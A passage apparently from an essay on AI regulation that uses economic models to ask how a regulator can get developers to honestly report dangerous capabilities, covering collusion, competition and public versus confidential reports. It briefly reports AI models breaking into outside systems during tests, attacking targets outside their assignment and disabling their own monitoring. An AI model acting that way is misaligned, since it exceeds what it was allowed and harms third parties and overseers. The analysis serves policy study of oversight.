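This is better than the uninformed loss of 6 only if *r* is above one-third, and better than the half-strict promise only if *r* is above two-thirds. Restricting a company because of someone else's admission would also be hard to defend in court.

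The regulator could instead use the comparison to choose its audits. Suppose *r* is 0.5 and the regulator can fully audit one developer in ten. It audits every developer that claims to be safe when a similar developer has admitted a danger. If everyone is honest, that means auditing 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of developers, which is the most it can audit. A dangerous developer that lies has a 50% chance of being contradicted by an honest rival, so its expected fine is 25, well above the 10 it saves by lying. With the same number of random audits, the expected fine was 5.

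But if both developers lie, their reports match and the regulator audits neither. Each has good reason to lie if it expects the other to, so they don't need to agree to it beforehand. The regulator would then depend on random audits again.

Developers can also collude when the regulator treats each according to the other's report. Suppose that each round brings two new models, which are either both dangerous or both safe. In a dangerous round, two honest developers lose 10 each through strict treatment, while two that lie lose only 5 each in expected fines. A developer that reports honestly while the other lies avoids the expected fine of 5 now. If its honesty ends the collusion, the developer loses an average of 0.2 × 5 = 1 in each later round. The collusion can therefore last if developers value the next round at least 5/6 as much as this one. In the running example they value it 0.9 as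 much, so they can keep lying.

The break-ins of 2026 suggest that some AI risks are correlated across developers, since models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all got into outside systems during tests. Companies that use the same methods may also share blind spots. If none of them can detect a certain kind of sabotage, they will all honestly report finding none, and comparing their reports won't reveal the problem.

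### Competition in the laboratory

In the food-stand experiment, talented workers often hid their ability so that their rent would not be raised later. Charness and colleagues also ran versions with competition, in which this hiding nearly disappeared, whether market conditions favored the firms or the workers.

Competition among firms can have this effect because a firm that raises the rent on a talented worker may lose that worker to another firm. Competition among workers for places can also have it, since a worker who hides talent may lose the place to someone who doesn't. *Turning the Ratchet* cites a 1992 paper by Kanemoto and MacLeod, which similarly argues that an employer is less able to exploit what it has learned about an experienced worker if other firms would hire that worker.

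Neither reason applies easily to AI regulation. Developers compete for customers, but they usually can't choose another regulator if theirs breaks a promise. If they could, a dangerous developer could also escape a justified restriction. In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) warns that American companies already look for a favorable agency when agencies' powers overlap.

Competition for places rewards people for revealing qualities that a firm wants, such as talent. A government could use it to get developers to show that they can test models quickly, for instance by giving contracts only to those with the best testing. But this would not get a developer to admit that its model is dangerous, because the admission would make it less likely to win a contract.

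### Promises that other developers can see

A regulator that watches several developers has more to lose by breaking a promise. *Turning the Ratchet* studies an employer with many workers, some of whom can produce more cheaply than others. The employer can make binding commitments for only one period at a time. It promises good terms to workers who reveal that their costs are low. If it later broke that promise, all the workers would see, and those who had not yet revealed their costs would never do so.

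In the best arrangement, the employer gives each worker who comes forward generous terms for several periods, then pays only enough to cover the worker's costs. The employer keeps its promises because other workers have yet to come forward. This works only if the information is worth more than it costs to obtain. In one numerical example with very patient players, high-cost workers have a cost of 3 per unit. The employer can get low-cost workers to come forward if their cost is 1.5 or 2, but not if it is 2.5, because identifying them is then worth too little.

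The running example shows how patient a regulator must be. Suppose that a developer releases one new model each round, with a 20% chance of danger that doesn't depend on earlier models, and that the regulator has promised half-strict treatment. When the developer admits a danger, breaking the promise reduces the regulator's loss in that round from 20 to 10. But developers then stop admitting dangers, so its expected loss in every later round is 6 instead of 4. If each round counts for δ times the one before, the regulator keeps its promise if:

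2 × δ ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 10, so δ ≥ 5/6

With the example's weight of 0.9, the later losses are worth 18 today, so the regulator is better off keeping its word. Unfortunately, the patience the regulator needs for this, 5/6, is also what the two developers needed to keep colluding.

The regulator's promise protects the developer only because new models keep arriving. If there is only one developer, and the regulator already knows about its lasting danger, the regulator would lose no future admissions by breaking the promise, however patient it is.

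With five developers each releasing a new model every round, the regulator would lose 10 in every later round if they all stopped admitting dangers. The regulator's temptation to break its promise depends on how many developers have just admitted one.

| Developers admitting a danger this round | Saving if the regulator breaks its promise to all of them | Lowest δ at which it keeps the promise |
|---|---|---|
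| 1 of 5 | 10 | 1/2 |
| 2 of 5 | 20 | 2/3 |
| 5 of 5 | 50 | 5/6 |

A regulator with several developers can usually make a more believable promise than a regulator with only one. Similarity between the developers' models makes their reports easier to compare, but if the models are very similar, many developers will admit the same danger at once, which is when the regulator is most tempted to break its promise.

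Larger dangers don't make the promise more believable either. As the expected harm of a dangerous model rises to 50 a round, the gain from breaking the promise and the value of future honesty grow in proportion, so the threshold stays at 5/6. Above 50, an uninformed regulator would restrict everyone, which limits its losses. If the harm is 80, breaking the promise to one developer saves 35, but that developer's future honesty is worth only 1 a round. For the regulator to keep its promise, the next round would have to count for at least 35/36 as much as this one.

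*Turning the Ratchet* also finds that the arrangement collapses if the number of workers is fixed and finite and everyone is very patient. Once the last worker has come forward, the employer has no reason to keep any promise. The last worker expects this and stays silent, which makes the previous worker the last, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. Replacing some of the workers over time can prevent the collapse. There are only a few large AI developers, so a regulator depends on their new models for new information. If dangerous capabilities pass from each model to its successor, the new models may provide very little.

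Other developers must also be able to see how the regulator treats an admission. Incident reports under California's SB 53 are confidential, so a developer may never find out what happened to a rival that made an admission. A regulator could solve this by publishing what it promised and what restriction it imposed, without the technical details. Rivals might be pleased to see a competitor treated harshly, but they would still learn what to expect if they made a similar admission.

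### Why more rivals can mean less information

*Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) finds that competition can make it harder for a regulator to learn from firms. In the model, a regulator must decide whether to permit a new technology. One firm, the incumbent, already dominates the market, and the others earn nothing unless the regulator permits the technology. Each firm has its own version of the technology, and the firm with the best version would take the whole market. The firms know how good every version is, but the regulator can learn this only from their recommendations.

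The incumbent recommends the technology only if its own version would win and would be more profitable than its existing product. The regulator can trust this recommendation because, in the model, a product that is better for the incumbent is also better for society. But the incumbent doesn't recommend a good technology that would let a rival win. Each of the other firms recommends the technology whenever its own version would win, even if that version is harmful, so the regulator can't infer from their support that the product is good.

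Suppose each firm's version has an even chance of being better than the existing product, and the regulator would ban the technology if it received no advice. In that case, the regulator permits the technology only if the incumbent recommends it.

| Number of firms | Chance that at least one version beats the existing product | Chance that the incumbent recommends the technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
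| 2 | 75% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 97% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |

More firms make a good product more likely but make the incumbent less likely to win. With enough firms, the regulator expects the best version to be good and permits the technology by default. It then learns of a problem only when no firm recommends the technology, which happens when the incumbent's version would win but the incumbent prefers its existing product. That case becomes rarer as more firms compete, so the regulator stops fewer of the harmful technologies.

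Callander and Li's main historical example is FM radio. In the 1930s RCA, which dominated American radio, warned the government that FM would interfere with existing AM stations and with television. The government restricted FM, and the public had to wait more than a decade for the better technology.

One possible remedy is to give the incumbent a temporary monopoly over the new technology. If each round counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, a ten-round monopoly would persuade an incumbent to recommend a technology it expected to lose to a rival afterward, as long as its own version earned at least 54% more than the existing product. Another remedy is to let the incumbent buy the firm with the best version. In the model, this brings the best product to market, but the incumbent pays nothing for the firm, so nobody else would have a reason to innovate. An AI regulator would probably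 not want to give one company that much power just to get better advice.

These results come from a setting that differs from the running example in what firms report and what happens if they lie, so they don't necessarily contradict the case for comparing developers. Callander and Li's firms give opinions about a single decision that affects them all. They can't provide hard evidence, and the regulator can't fine them for lying or commit to a policy. In the running example, each developer reports on its own model and is treated separately, and an audit can expose a lie.

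Callander and Li acknowledge that with three or more firms, the regulator could identify a single liar by comparing its answer with the truthful answers of the others. They set this outcome aside because firms with nothing to gain from the decision would probably not bother to lobby, but a reporting law can require those firms to answer.

The regulator should ask rivals for facts it can check and be more skeptical of their advice about what to permit. If a developer says a certain test exposes a danger in a competitor's model, the regulator can run the test. But a developer that only says a competitor's whole approach is too risky may want to keep that competitor out of the market.

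In his essay, Callander is more optimistic about rivalry. He hopes that if the AI industry splits into competing political camps, companies will reveal more of what they know when they lobby. But he also expects the first companies in a market to lobby for standards that favor their own technology. The regulator may then hear a lot about the weaknesses of newer approaches but very little about those of the established one.

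### Customers and investors as readers

A developer may want regulators to think its model is harmless and customers to think it is powerful. If everyone reads the same report, the developer could lose sales by playing down a dangerous ability.

*Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets* (Robert Gertner, Robert Gibbons and David Scharfstein, 1988) models a company that wants investors to believe it is profitable so that they will finance it cheaply. But a competitor that learned the company was profitable might compete harder, and both audiences can see how the company raises money. In the model, whether that financing choice reveals the company's profitability depends on whether revealing it would raise or lower the company's average profits from selling its products, so a second audience doesn't guarantee an honest report.

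*Countervailing Incentives in Agency Problems* (1989), by Tracy Lewis and David Sappington, is about someone who gains by exaggerating in some situations and by understating in others. These motives can partly cancel out, which reduces the information rent, so the party designing the contract may benefit from deliberately creating the second motive. But the best contract often gives the same terms to people in a range of situations, so it may not fully reveal which situation each person is in.

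In the running example, suppose that publicly admitting a dangerous capability brings the developer extra sales worth *g*, because customers want a powerful model. If the regulator's response is a fraction *x* of strict treatment, an admission costs the developer 10*x* − *g*. Lying still costs 5 on average, so the developer tells the truth if:

*x* ≤ 0.5 + *g* ÷ 10

| Extra sales from a public admission (*g*) | Highest *x* compatible with truth | Regulator's expected loss |
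|---|---|---|
| −3 (customers leave) | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| 5 to 10 | 1 | 2 |

When *g* is between 5 and 10, the regulator can be fully strict and still get honest reports. If *g* is above 10 and the regulator doesn't also punish exaggeration, even a developer with a safe model gains by claiming it is dangerous. Every developer then makes the same claim, so the regulator again learns nothing.

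Confidential reports lose this advantage. A developer can privately tell the regulator that its model can't break into protected networks while telling customers that it is the best hacking tool on the market. Since customers never see the report, *g* is zero and the regulator has to rely on the half-strict promise again. Public documents don't solve the problem if the developer can use an impressive test for its advertising and an easier one for its safety report. A regulator could require developers' safety filings to include every test result they advertise, and ask developers to explain any differences.

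### OpenAI's declaration about Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. Two days later it began releasing the model and described it on the launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, as state of the art in cybersecurity, among other fields. The company warned about an ability and advertised it in the same week, as one would expect if the motives to warn and to advertise were working against each other.

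The declaration had some downsides for OpenAI. Reuters reported in August that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, after saying that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. But OpenAI planned to expand access to a less restricted version, so those cyber capabilities could eventually attract customers.

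Independent evidence suggests the claim wasn't just advertising. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. Astra completed a simulated attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

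This is still weak evidence that customers made OpenAI honest. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, few people would have believed OpenAI if it had claimed its newest model was harmless, and outside testers could have contradicted the claim. OpenAI also wrote the definition of "Critical" and decided most of the consequences itself, whereas the theory concerns a developer that expects a regulator to act on its admission. A better test would compare many public and confidential reports about similar capabilities. If the theory is right, developers should admit more in public about abilities customers want, such as finding flaws in software, than about abilities few customers would pay for, such as helping with a pathogen.

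### Failures that put off every audience

Developers have reason to hide safeguard failures from customers and investors as well as from the regulator. Customers don't want an agent that breaks into government websites or disables its own monitoring, and investors worry about lawsuits. A developer that reports such a failure publicly may lose sales as well as face a restriction. Like the threat of a lawsuit, the lost sales limit how strict the regulator can be without discouraging reports. A confidential report avoids the lost sales.

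The same model can raise both kinds of issue. Astra's skill at cyberattacks may attract a security company, but its attacks on targets nobody had assigned would worry almost any customer. A regulator could therefore ask for a public statement of what a model can do and a confidential report on how its safeguards failed. The regulator would still need to warn anyone the failure had put at risk.

SB 53 already partly follows this division, but it also keeps the quarterly summaries of risk from internal models confidential. A powerful unreleased model might well impress investors, so a short public statement of its capabilities could give a developer some reason not to understate them. The developer might object that rivals would learn how far ahead it was.
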